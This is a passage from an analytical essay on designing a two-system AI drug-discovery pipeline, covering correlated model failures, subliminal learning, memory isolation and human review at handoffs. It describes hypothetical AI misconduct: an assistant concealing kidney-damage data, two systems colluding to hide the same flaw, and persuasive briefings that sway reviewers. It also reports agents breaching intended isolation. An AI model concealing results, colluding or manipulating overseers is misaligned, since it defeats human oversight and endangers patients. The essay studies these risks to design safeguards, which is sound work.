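Integration would be hard to avoid if an AI had to become good at nearly everything to become a good scientist. The AI researcher Richard Ngo gave a reason to doubt this in a debate with Yudkowsky. He argued that evolution adapted human brains very little to science and much more to competing with other people, so an AI that matched Einstein at science should be much easier to build than one that matched him at taking over the world.

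Critics reply that scientific ability overlaps with the ability to gain power. Designing an experiment means planning several steps ahead, imagining what could go wrong and questioning one's own assumptions, all of which would also help in a struggle for power. Even if Ngo is right about which ability is easier to build, a system that learns to plan experiments may also learn much of what it would need to gain power.

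Shah and Garrabrant disagreed about how an AI would learn scientific reasoning. Shah took AlphaFold as proof that an AI can do some superhuman science without learning from people, but he would bet against training one that way to reason well about science in general. Without human examples, developers might have to rely on something like evolution to discover good reasoning, and he thought it much easier to learn from people who already reason well. Garrabrant suggested that an AI might learn mathematics the way some programs learn Go, by playing against themselves, and that people could then turn physics problems into mathematical ones. He admitted he didn't know how to get from there to something like a reliable brain scanner.

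Work so far fits Shah's expectation fairly well. AlphaFold, EDEN and the models that designed NG1 each perform a task that people defined in advance. Systems that choose their own hypotheses, such as Co-Scientist, run on models trained on an enormous amount of human writing. This pattern may partly reflect what companies have paid for, since a general model can be sold to far more customers than a chemistry model without any social knowledge.

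Developers may not need to settle the question for the antibiotic, because people can decide which bacterium to kill and what the drug must do, and specialist models can already design candidates. But suppose a project began by asking why an infection keeps returning in certain patients. The cause could be the bacterium, the dose, or patients stopping their pills when they felt better, and a system that knew nothing about people would never suggest the last of these.

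## Whether separate memory, goals and developers make failures independent

Splitting the work between two systems makes some harms less likely and others more likely. Suppose each system fails on a fraction p of the drugs it works on, and let r be the correlation between their failures. If r is 0, the two fail independently. If r is 1, they always fail on the same drugs. The chance that both fail on a given drug is

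P(both fail) = p² + r × p × (1 − p)

Suppose two systems each fail on 5% of drugs. If their failures are independent, both fail on 0.25% of drugs, or one in 400. If their failures are positively correlated, they fail on the same drugs more often than chance would predict. With a correlation of 0.5, both fail on about 2.6% of drugs, or one in 38.

Other harms require only one system to fail. If two independent systems each fail on 5% of drugs, at least one fails on 1 − (1 − 0.05)², or 9.75%, of them, so for these harms two systems are worse than one with the same 5% failure rate. Correlation lowers the 9.75% figure because the failures overlap more often.

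| Correlation r | Both systems fail | At least one fails |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 9.75% |
| 0.25 | 1.4% | 8.6% |
| 0.5 | 2.6% | 7.4% |
| 1 | 5% | 5% |

Harm from slow kidney damage may require both systems to fail or only one, depending on what the trial shows. If the one-year trial detects a rise in creatinine that the regulator would act on, patients are harmed only if the scientific system misses the damage and the assistant then conceals the creatinine figures. If nothing shows up until the second year, even an honest filing will get the drug approved, so the scientific system's failure is enough. The assistant can also cause harm on its own, for example by recommending too high a dose of a good drug to doctors.

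The comparison with a single system assumes that an AI doing both jobs fails no more often than an AI doing one, which may unduly favor integration. If a narrower job cut each system's failure rate to 2.5%, at least one of two independent systems would fail on 4.9% of drugs, about as often as the single system would.

Correlation also matters more as the systems become more reliable. If each system fails on one drug in 1,000, both fail on one in a million when their failures are independent, but on about one in 2,000 when r is 0.5. Most of the benefit of a second reliable system therefore depends on r being close to 0, and the four separations are supposed to keep it low.

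### Different developers

The most direct evidence on separate developers comes from language models. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. On HELM, a Stanford leaderboard with 71 models and 14,042 multiple-choice questions, pairs did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among three wrong answers. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models and 12,032 questions, most with ten options, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

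Kim and colleagues then looked for features that predicted agreement. On HELM, coming from the same company raised agreement by about 2 percentage points. Their regression implies that it rose by about 13.5 points when both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average. On the Hugging Face leaderboard the two effects were closer, at 6.6 points for the same company and 5 for accuracy. Choosing models from different companies helps a little, but a developer who wants the two best models will tend to get two that make the same mistakes.

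Buyers who go by company names can also mistake connected models for independent ones. A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relationship between them.

These percentages can't be used as r because they only cover cases where both models failed, and r depends on how often that happens. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports how strongly models' errors were correlated on forecasting questions. The correlation was 0.68 for two runs of the same model and 0.40 for models from different families. With p at 5%, the formula then gives joint failure rates of about 3.5% and 2.1%. Switching to a different family removes roughly 40% of the joint failures, whereas full independence would remove 93%. However, the models in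 that experiment were wrong about 30% of the time, and rarer failures may be more or less correlated.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports a higher figure. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro gave probabilities for 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. But Spiro measured error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. Two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any particular misconception, so 0.77 is probably too high to use for r.

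Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, built a measure that corrects for accuracy. Two good models agree often simply because both are right, so the measure, called CAPA, counts only agreement beyond that:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The expected agreement is how often two independent models with the same accuracies would agree. For example, two models that are each right on 80% of ten-option questions should agree on about 64% of them by chance. If they agree on 75%, κ is about 0.30. The full measure also uses the probability each model assigns to each option, so two models that split 51 to 49 in opposite directions count as nearly alike.

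Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in its group. Similarity rose with accuracy on both question sets. Harder questions explained little of the trend, which was stronger in models trained to follow instructions. Its cause remains unclear, and the tests were all multiple choice, a very different task from writing a filing.

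Goel and colleagues also tested language models as judges, which is relevant to the AI critics and monitors that some versions of the design add. Nine models judged other models' written answers without seeing the correct ones. All nine gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. A critic that shares the scientific system's misconceptions would tend to accept its errors as correct.

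A more recent study suggests that developers could measure differences between models instead of relying on company names. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) collected replies from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and ran them through a compression program. Such programs save space by reusing repeated patterns, so two models' replies compress well together when they share many patterns. They then checked how often the same models gave the same wrong answers on ten unrelated benchmarks. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum, shared failure averaged 0.167 for the most similar pairs and 0.086 for the most different. Differences in the meaning of the replies predicted almost none of the shared failure. The association between shared patterns and shared failure was modest, and even the most different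 pairs failed together more often than chance would predict.

### Systems with different jobs

All these studies compare language models on the same questions, but the two systems in the antibiotic pipeline do different jobs, so they can't choose the same wrong answer. Spiro suggests that language models make similar errors because they learn from much the same internet text, get similar training from human feedback and have similar architectures. A system trained only on a library of chemicals resembles an assistant at most in its architecture, which is a good reason to expect a lower r. That reason is weaker if the scientific system is itself a language model trained on the same papers as the assistant.

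Two systems with nothing in common can still fail on the same cases, because some cases are hard for any system. Suppose one molecule in ten is hard, and each system fails on 41% of the hard ones and 1% of the rest. Each then fails on 5% overall. Even if their failures are independent within each group, the two systems fail together on 1.7% of molecules, nearly seven times the 0.25% expected if their failures were independent overall. The correlation (r) between their failures is 0.30.

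Software engineers found something like this decades ago. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the computer uses the majority result. Engineers calculated the method's reliability by assuming that the versions would fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 programs from one specification for a simple anti-missile system, and were told not to discuss the work with each other. After each program had passed 200 acceptance tests, Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on a million random cases.

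Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right more than 99% of the time. If they had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 126 of the million cases, but this happened on 1,255. On two cases, eight programs failed at once. Programs from different universities also failed together. One Virginia program failed 323 times, and a particular Irvine program failed on every one of those cases too, so r is about 0.59 for that pair.

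Some of the shared mistakes were in geometry. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one student forgot the 180-degree case, which is easy to overlook, even though none of them had copied from each other.

Knight and Leveson offered another explanation, which applies well to drugs. Ordinary testing may catch unusual mistakes and miss the common ones, because the people who write the tests share the misconceptions of the people who write the programs. In the pipeline, laboratory tests catch many of the errors that only one system would make. The remaining errors are more likely to involve things nobody thought to measure, such as kidney function after two years. The scientific system has no data on these, and the assistant has no trial result that would make it add a warning.

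The experiment used students and a single small problem, and Knight and Leveson cautioned that the result might not extend to other programs. They concluded only that N-version programming may be less reliable than the theory predicts. Its supporters criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some of the critics had described it inaccurately. The question has become practical again because language models have made it easy to produce many versions of a program, as Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) points out.

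The company could measure r for its own two systems, but it would need many drugs. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argued that experiments can't justify the independence assumption for software that must almost never fail. Drug development has the same problem, even though its failure rates are much higher. To show with 95% confidence that both systems fail together on no more than 0.25% of drugs, the company would have to follow about 1,200 drugs from design to long-term use without a single joint failure. It could instead run simulated projects using molecules with flaws planted by experts, but these would include only flaws the experts had thought of.

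### Shared base models

Two developers can also end up with closely related systems if both start from the same base model and train it further for their own purposes. The systems then share the base model's blind spots, and traits may also pass between them unusually easily.

In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported an effect called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the set-up. Researchers tell a "teacher" model that it is obsessed with cats and have it continue sequences of numbers. They then train a "student" model on those numbers, which contain no mention of cats. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it sometimes says "cat". The effect appeared reliably in several OpenAI models, and also in the open model Qwen2.5-7B.

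Cloud and colleagues found that the effect mostly depended on the teacher and student sharing a base model. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) summarises their theoretical explanation, which is that two models with the same starting weights respond to training in closely related ways. Under suitable conditions, training the student to imitate any of the teacher's outputs moves the student's weights in a direction aligned with the teacher, even if those outputs are numbers that have nothing to do with cats.

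Later experiments with different base models gave mixed results. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer between the open models Qwen and OLMo in either direction. *Beyond Owls* (2026) tested a skill, counting letters, instead of a preference. Training on a teacher's answers to unrelated questions improved a student with the same base model, but a student with a different base model scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for a control.

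Other researchers found transfer between model families, though much less than within one. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), two student models were trained on the same million number sequences, generated by a Qwen teacher model that favored cats. The Qwen student named cats in 57 to 80% of its answers, depending on the settings. The student built on Meta's Llama model named cats in a few percent of its answers, up from none in 1,000 before training.

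Tang and colleagues tested far more combinations, using small models whose starting weights, training data and architecture they could vary separately. When teacher and student were the same Pythia model, 97% of the students showed the preference more strongly than any control did, with a median gain of 35 percentage points. When one was Pythia and the other was OLMo, which has a different architecture, 14% did, and the median gain among those was 2.5 points. The effect doesn't require a shared base model, but it is much weaker without one.

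It's unclear how far findings about a preference for cats apply to drug safety. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) notes that experiments of this kind can't show whether the student has acquired the teacher's preference or only the concept. A tendency to understate long-term risks might transfer more easily than a preference for cats, or less easily.

Subliminal learning also requires training. An assistant doesn't acquire the scientific system's traits this way just by reading its list of molecules, and the two-system design never trains either system on the other's output. Both systems could still acquire the same traits indirectly if their developers bought synthetic training data generated by the same general model. Each developer should therefore record which models produced its training data, and somebody independent should compare the records.

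Cleaning the data may not help much. Tang and colleagues replaced a teacher's numbers with random ones that matched their frequencies but had no meaningful order. In three Pythia models, 40 to 92% of the transfer remained, although in OLMo models only 5 to 36% did. If the company trained the assistant on the scientific system's lists, sorting them first would not be enough, because the frequency of each kind of molecule could still carry a signal. Text may be even riskier, since other experiments have passed preferences between model families through ordinary writing.

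### Separate memory

Separate memory prevents one system from picking up mistakes that the other has saved. If the scientific system saves a wrong toxicity value in a file the assistant can read, the assistant will probably repeat it in the filing.

A cheaper alternative would be to use one model for both jobs and tell it to keep them apart. The instruction might be to ignore all notes about trial doctors while working on molecules. Cheng and Song (2026), in *When the Loop Closes*, explain why this is weaker than leaving the notes out. A language model works out each new word from the text in its context, the material it has in front of it at the time. It gives each piece of that text a weight through a function called softmax:

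weight of piece i = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

Here sᵢ is a score for how relevant piece i is to what the model is currently working out. An exponential is never zero, so every piece the model can see gets a weight above zero. The instruction to ignore the notes is also text in the context, so it can reduce the notes' weight but not bring it to zero. That requires removing the notes from the context or blocking the model's access to them in software.

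A small weight may not matter in practice. A piece of text that scores 10 points lower than another gets about 1/22,000 of its weight. So the argument shows that the instruction isn't guaranteed to work, but not that it usually fails. But the notes score highest when they are most relevant, which is also when the designers most want the model to ignore them. For example, a note that trial doctors worry about kidneys is very relevant when the model is estimating how confident to be about a kidney risk.

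Cheng and Song also describe a person who built a personal assistant with three modes in one context and elaborate rules to keep them apart. Private material meant for one mode still influenced the others. In a second version, the person had to end the conversation before changing modes, and the problem didn't recur. The argument about softmax doesn't depend on this case, which is weak evidence because it involves one person who designed both versions. Cheng and Song acknowledge that other explanations are possible.

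Systems that are meant to be separate can still exchange information. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, found that roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. The company developing the antibiotic should therefore have outsiders test the isolation regularly instead of relying on the design documents. Using two developers helps because their systems are less likely to run on the same internal services.

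Even perfect isolation deliberately leaves one channel open, the approved summary. If the handoff team forgets to list a risk there, the assistant won't have information about it, and a program that checks the filing against the summary won't detect that anything is missing. The scientific system's error and the assistant's omission then have the same cause, even though the two systems share no memory.

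### Separate goals

Separate goals remove one reason the systems might fail together. If training doesn't reward the assistant when a molecule succeeds, it gives the assistant no incentive to cover up the scientific system's mistakes. Developers can control this directly because they decide what to reward.

Giving the two systems different rewards doesn't supply knowledge that both lack. Suppose developers reward the scientific system for molecules that pass every toxicity test, and the assistant for filings that report every trial result. A drug that damages kidneys after two years would fully satisfy both goals, because both depend on the same short-term data.

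*The Self Driving Portfolio* (2026) makes a similar point about finance. It describes 21 AI agents that build investment portfolios by different methods and review one another's work. It argues that giving the agents different objectives only partly offsets the risk that agents sharing a base model will share its errors. It suggests using several base models and adding conventional programs that don't depend on a language model. This is an argument rather than a test result, but it applies fairly well to the antibiotic example. A conventional program that calculates the dose from body weight and kidney function can be wrong, but it is unlikely to be wrong for the same reasons as the assistant.

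Giving the two systems opposed goals might make their failures negatively correlated. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, agents instructed to bet against the truth had errors that correlated at −0.33 with those of honest agents. But those agents were wrong on purpose, which would be unacceptable in a system that prepares medical filings. Negative correlation would also add little benefit beyond independence. When each system fails on 5% of drugs, r can't fall below about −0.05, where they never fail together. Lowering r from 0 to that minimum prevents joint failures on 0.25% of drugs, compared with about 2.4% for lowering it from 0.5 to 0.

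These calculations and the benchmark studies concern honest mistakes, made while trying to answer correctly. Deliberate failures could follow a different pattern. If both systems had learned to hide the same kind of flaw, they might fail independently on ordinary drugs but together on nearly every drug that had it. A low r on ordinary drugs would then be weak evidence against the collusion that Yudkowsky and Drexler argued over. Collusion depends on which goals the systems have actually learned, and developers can't infer those from the rewards they chose.

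## Whether people at the handoff catch what matters

If both systems miss the kidney damage, the people at the handoff may still catch it. They do three jobs, each of which needs a different skill and tends to go wrong in a different way.

| Job | Skill it needs | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the specification | Knowing what patients need and restating it as something measurable | Leaving out a requirement, or choosing a convenient measure that misleads |
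| Judging the scientific result | Enough chemistry and medicine to notice what the record doesn't cover | Accepting a wrong prediction because it looks well supported |
| Deciding what the assistant may receive and say | Reading closely for omissions, and refusing when the case for approval sounds good | Approving out of habit, or after a persuasive explanation |

People are probably hardest to replace when they write the specification. Ai2's *The hard parts of AI-assisted science* (2026) describes AutoDiscovery, a system that proposed hypotheses to cancer researchers. Some were statistically surprising but made little biological or clinical sense, and the system became much more useful once the researchers added what they knew.

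Experts can still choose the wrong measure. In *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*, Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent compare ways of making an organic dye. Some of the chemicals used up nearly all the starting material but produced less than a tenth as much dye as the best one. If the researchers had asked for the reaction that used up the most starting material, the agent would have recommended one that made little dye. Similarly, "no kidney damage in a one-year trial" is easy to measure, but patients want healthy kidneys for much longer than a year.

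### Teams of people and AI

Many experiments bear on the second job, judging a result. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments that tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. They used a measure called Hedges' g, which is roughly

g = (average score of the team − average score of the comparison) / standard deviation

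Teams of a person and an AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, as a person does at the handoff.

Teams of people and AI did better than either alone when the people were better than the AI at the task (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). In one set of experiments that used the same design for several tasks, people identifying birds were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the team 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the team 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves.

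A physician judging whether frail patients could manage six doses a day is probably like the bird experts, but a chemist judging from a molecule's structure whether it will slowly damage kidneys may be more like the people reading hotel reviews.

In *AutoAnalysis* (2026), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the studies. Across 420 papers, human-AI teams again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of people or AI alone (g = −0.35), though only 171 of the 1,955 results allowed the second comparison. Teams did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, which is mildly encouraging for a handoff where each has a defined job. But that finding is exploratory, and the researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage.

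The reviewers are mainly there for the rare case in which the AI is badly wrong or has bad goals, and we can learn little about that case from average scores. Even so, the results are worrying, because people seem worst at judging when to overrule an AI in the tasks where it usually beats them. A company that cared only about average accuracy might also take these results as a reason to drop the reviewers wherever the AI is better.

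### Wrong advice that looks right

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice uncritically. Dratsch and colleagues tested it on 27 radiologists, who read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a wrong suggestion cut the share of correct readings from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The AI was simulated, so these figures measure how people respond to apparent AI advice, not how any real product performs.

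In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), Chanda, Wies and colleagues used a real system that cites medical sources. Each of 46 physicians answered 16 dermatology questions, first alone and then after seeing the system's answer and citations. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 correct ones.

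Citations made a large difference when a physician was right and the system was wrong. Physicians kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases where no citation seemed to support the system's answer, but in only 8 of 23 where one did, though these numbers are small. In the antibiotic pipeline, the scientific system's fixed format leaves no room for citations, but the assistant's filings will contain many.

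Other results are milder. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, and wrong AI advice overturned a correct judgement in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. The 560 include assessments in which the advice was right, so the 7% isn't comparable with Chanda's figure. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in real clinics, where a classifier could barely distinguish the notes of physicians who had the chatbot's help from those of physicians who didn't. Physicians evidently don't always copy what an AI gives them, though this is weak evidence about how they respond to a serious error.

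Deference also grows as advice becomes harder to check, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. Reviewers can't quickly check a prediction about kidneys two years from now, so they may defer most where the scientific system has the least data.

Asking people to decide before they see the AI's recommendation reduces over-reliance, according to *Trusting the Tool* (2026), but doesn't eliminate it. Chanda's physicians wrote down their own answers first and still gave them up. Warnings about particular cases may also help. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians worked through six cases with ChatGPT-5.1 recommendations, three of which contained serious planted errors. Physicians who also saw the model's general accuracy and a rating of each recommendation, based on three language models from different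 families, scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest. Such a rating would help less with a flaw that all three models miss.

Most of these experiments test errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice. If people miss the kidney damage, it will more likely be because the AI didn't flag it, which is an error of omission.

### Illusions of understanding

Reviewers are less likely to look for an omission if they already feel they understand the molecule. In *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, Messeri and Crockett (2024) argue that AI tools can make scientists believe they understand more than they do.

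Under the illusion of explanatory depth, people mistake good predictions for an explanation. A chemist whose toxicity model is usually right may feel she knows why a molecule is safe. Under the illusion of exploratory breadth, people mistake the questions a tool can answer for all the questions worth asking. If the record has fields for potency, toxicity and stability, a team may not think to ask about anything else. Under the illusion of objectivity, people assume a tool's output reflects no point of view, although its developers chose its training data.

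Some of the evidence comes from psychology experiments. When online participants were told that scientists understood a phenomenon well, they reported understanding it better themselves, even though they hadn't learned how it worked. People who search the internet for explanations, and students who answer test questions with AI help, also overestimate what they know. At the handoff, the chemists and the physicians may each assume that the other group has thought about the kidneys.

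The two-system design could make some of this worse. Messeri and Crockett cite experiments in which people preferred simple, quantitative explanations, and they note that people sometimes feel they understand something when they don't. A fixed-format record is very simple and almost entirely quantitative. A system with no knowledge of people is also easy to mistake for a neutral one.

Messeri and Crockett didn't test drug reviewers, so it's uncertain how strongly any of this affects experts. They recommend teams with varied training and backgrounds. Before the release decision, the antibiotic company could also ask each reviewer to write down how the molecule leaves the body and which safety claims rest on a measurement. Reviewers who can't do so would still have time to fill the gap.

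### Approving out of habit

The handoff team makes a few large decisions, such as releasing the molecule, and many small ones about what the assistant may see or send. Programmers who use AI agents make similar small decisions all day. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of its programming agent's requests to run commands or take similar steps. They rejected 39% of the whole plans the agent presented.

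Most of the requests were probably harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people were careless. To check whether they were, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time. They refused about 17% early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

An automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Of the 116 it let through, the testers caught six, so using both checks would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. If the two checks had failed independently, the testers would have caught about 16.

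Anthropic published these figures to support a product change that replaces human approval with the classifier. The testers also had little to lose, because they weren't working on their own code. But the commands were obviously dangerous, and a missing caveat in a drug summary is much harder to spot.

Reviewers can miss what matters partly because of what they are shown. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging or mishandling files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the request showed a command but not what it would do to the files. A request to "send version 14 of the summary" has the same fault if it doesn't show that someone has removed the line about creatinine.

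The company also shouldn't treat frequent approval as a sign that the packages are good. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggests that repeated approval can reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver. In interviews for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), some people said they had deliberately stopped checking an agent's work, while others had stopped without noticing. But fewer manual approvals don't always mean less oversight. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Anthropic data suggesting that experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt the agent more often.

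*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats a reviewer's attention as limited and argues that someone who gets five requests will read them more carefully than someone who gets three hundred. In the antibiotic pipeline, fixed rules could handle routine requests, leaving people to read each new version of the summary and each filing.

### When the assistant briefs the reviewer

Careful readers may still approve something they shouldn't if the assistant explains it to them. Suppose the assistant puts the creatinine figures in a table on page 400 and tells the reviewer in a note that this is normal practice. The note may be accurate, but the reviewer is getting her information from the system she is supposed to check. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that human oversight means little unless people can independently see what is happening.

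In June 2026, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the University of Oxford and other universities released *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026), which reports four experiments with 18,978 text conversations. In one, 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, tried to change people's views on British policy questions. They shifted agreement by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a neutral chat. The AI systems shifted it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

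People were also poor at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (r = 0.05) with whether people felt the persuader had lied or made things up.

The AI's advantage seems to have come from volume. It averaged 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI's replies to human length and speed, its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12. It then did no better than debaters who had been coached for eight hours with the AI that had beaten them.

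Given this finding, the handoff team could limit the assistant's notes to, say, one page and ten claims, each with a reference to the trial data. This would help but wouldn't make the notes harmless, because the coached debaters still shifted views by 9.7 points.

The study may overstate the danger to a drug reviewer. The participants were online volunteers discussing politics with an AI that the researchers had told to persuade them. A physician reviewing trial data knows far more about her subject. The AI's advantage over people was smaller among participants who knew more about the issue, at 5.4 points compared with 7.0. The effect also faded, from 12.9 points immediately after the conversation to 1.9 points five to ten months later, but a reviewer might approve the filing before it faded.

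It therefore seems safest for reviewers to get their briefing from the handoff team and the raw data, and to read the assistant's explanation last, if at all. The basic design already works this way for the decision to release the molecule, but not for later decisions about filings and letters.

### One bad package in a thousand

Even reviewers who read carefully and resist persuasion will, like the assistant's monitor, raise mostly false alarms if bad packages are rare. A package here is anything the team examines before passing it on, such as a list of molecules, a summary or a question from trial doctors. Suppose one package in 1,000 is bad, and a reviewer flags 70% of the bad ones and 5% of the good ones. The chance that a flagged package is really bad is

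P(bad | flagged) = (0.001 × 0.70) / (0.001 × 0.70 + 0.999 × 0.05) ≈ 1.4%

A reviewer who handles 1,000 packages a year would raise about 50 flags, and in about half of years every one would be false. Each false flag delays the work, and she has to explain it to colleagues. After a few years, she may reasonably conclude that her flags are nearly always wrong and start raising fewer.

The company might not notice if she becomes half as likely to flag any package, good or bad. The share of her flags that are correct would stay at 1.4%, but the share of bad packages she misses would rise from 30% to 65%. The table shows this case and several possible remedies, assuming the checks fail independently.

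| Arrangement, for 100,000 packages of which 100 are bad | Bad packages caught | Good packages flagged | Flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One alert reviewer | 70 | 4,995 | 1.4% |
| One tired reviewer | 35 | 2,498 | 1.4% |
| Two reviewers, either can flag | 91 | 9,740 | 0.9% |
| Two reviewers, both must flag | 49 | 250 | 16% |
| One reviewer, then a physical test of whatever she flags | 63 | 50 | 56% |

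Adding a second reviewer catches more bad packages if either person can stop a release, but nearly doubles the false alarms. Requiring both to object eliminates most of a single reviewer's false alarms, but also almost a third of that reviewer's real catches. Two reviewers who have read the same persuasive note also won't miss problems independently. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5 and either can stop a release, the pair would catch about 80 bad packages instead of 91.

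The last row assumes a test that detects 90% of bad packages and wrongly fails 1% of good ones. The test makes flags much easier to raise, because a measurement settles most of them without an argument. But the 30 bad packages that the reviewer never flagged don't get tested, so the company should also test every molecule before review where it can afford to.

Planted errors can counter the loss of attention. If the company adds one flawed package for every 50 real ones, about 23% of flags will be correct, so the reviewer has a reason to keep looking. The company also learns how much she catches. With 100 planted errors, an estimated catch rate of 70% would have a margin of error of about nine points either way, precise enough to distinguish the alert reviewer from the tired one. The estimate covers only the kinds of error that people thought to plant, and the company must remove every planted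 error before anything reaches the assistant.

### What a laboratory test can settle

Defenders of the two-system design can reply that most of this evidence concerns people judging claims, while a laboratory test doesn't depend on anyone's judgement of an argument. In the dye experiment, the agent identified the product from its chemical signals, and three organic chemists agreed that the signals fitted. Liu and colleagues then made a sample of the known dye and measured it the same way. The signals matched, which is much stronger evidence than a fourth chemist's agreement would have been.

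The reply works well for effects that appear quickly, such as binding to a target or poisoning human cells. If anyone doubts the result, another laboratory can repeat the test.

People still have to choose the tests and interpret them. In the weakest dye reactions, an impurity contributed to the signal, so the agent reported those results only as upper limits. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* draws a similar lesson from the controversy over A-Lab, a robotic laboratory that makes new materials, and notes that results from physical experiments can still be misread.

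The reply fails for hidden long-term effects. If a side effect appears in one in 1,000 patients during a trial, a trial with 300 patients has a 26% chance (1 − 0.999³⁰⁰) of including an affected patient, and a trial with 3,000 has a 95% chance. If the damage starts only after the trial ends, the trial cannot detect it, however many patients take part.

Without a test result that shows a problem, the team again has to use its judgement to decide whether to require a two-year animal study or to follow patients after approval. If an assistant persuades the team to skip the animal study, there will be no results from it that could show the assistant was wrong.

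### Human approval in AI-run laboratories

Researchers building AI-run laboratories face the same choice between many small approvals and a few large ones, and several now favour fewer, larger approvals. Le Cong, a Stanford professor and co-founder of the laboratory AI system LabOS, told the biotechnology magazine GEN that scientists should frame the objectives, set the constraints, govern the risks and interpret the results, while AI carries out the experiments. He recommends telling the AI that any action missing from the protocol needs human approval. This lets people focus on exceptions, but an instruction in a prompt is a weaker safeguard than a rule built into the software.

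Liu and colleagues put the rules in software. Before the dye experiments, a researcher approved the objective, the measure of success, the instrument method, the samples the agent could use, and limits on the number and size of its measurements. The researcher also had to switch on the agent's access and could stop the agent at any time. Within those limits, the agent chose and ran measurements without asking. It submitted 13 samples during the longest stretch without a message from the researcher, which lasted nearly eight and a half hours. When the agent tried to run a sample before the researcher had given it access, the software blocked the attempt.

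Software checks don't replace the laboratory's ordinary safety procedures. *Safe-SDL* (2026) proposes safety boundaries and controls for AI-run laboratories, partly because language models lack the practical understanding of physical hazards that people gain through training. *Making Self-Driving Laboratories Auditable* (2026) says that institutional approval and on-site training are still necessary.

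The dye experiment also revealed a weakness in approving everything at the start. About 20 minutes after approving the plan, the researcher wanted every sample measured, which meant raising the limit from 20 measurements to 30. The software had no way to amend an approved plan, so the change went into the record without a new approval. This change was harmless, but in the antibiotic pipeline a similar shortcut could remove a required kidney study. Any change to an approved plan should need approval from the same two people who approved the original.

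## What separation costs in speed and competitiveness

Every approval takes time, and the delay matters more when the rest of the work is faster. Suppose a research cycle has 1 day of AI work, 3 days of handoff and 10 days of experiment. The handoff lengthens the cycle from 11 days to 14, an increase of 27%. If automation cuts the experiment to 1 day, the same handoff lengthens the cycle from 2 days to 5, an increase of 150%.

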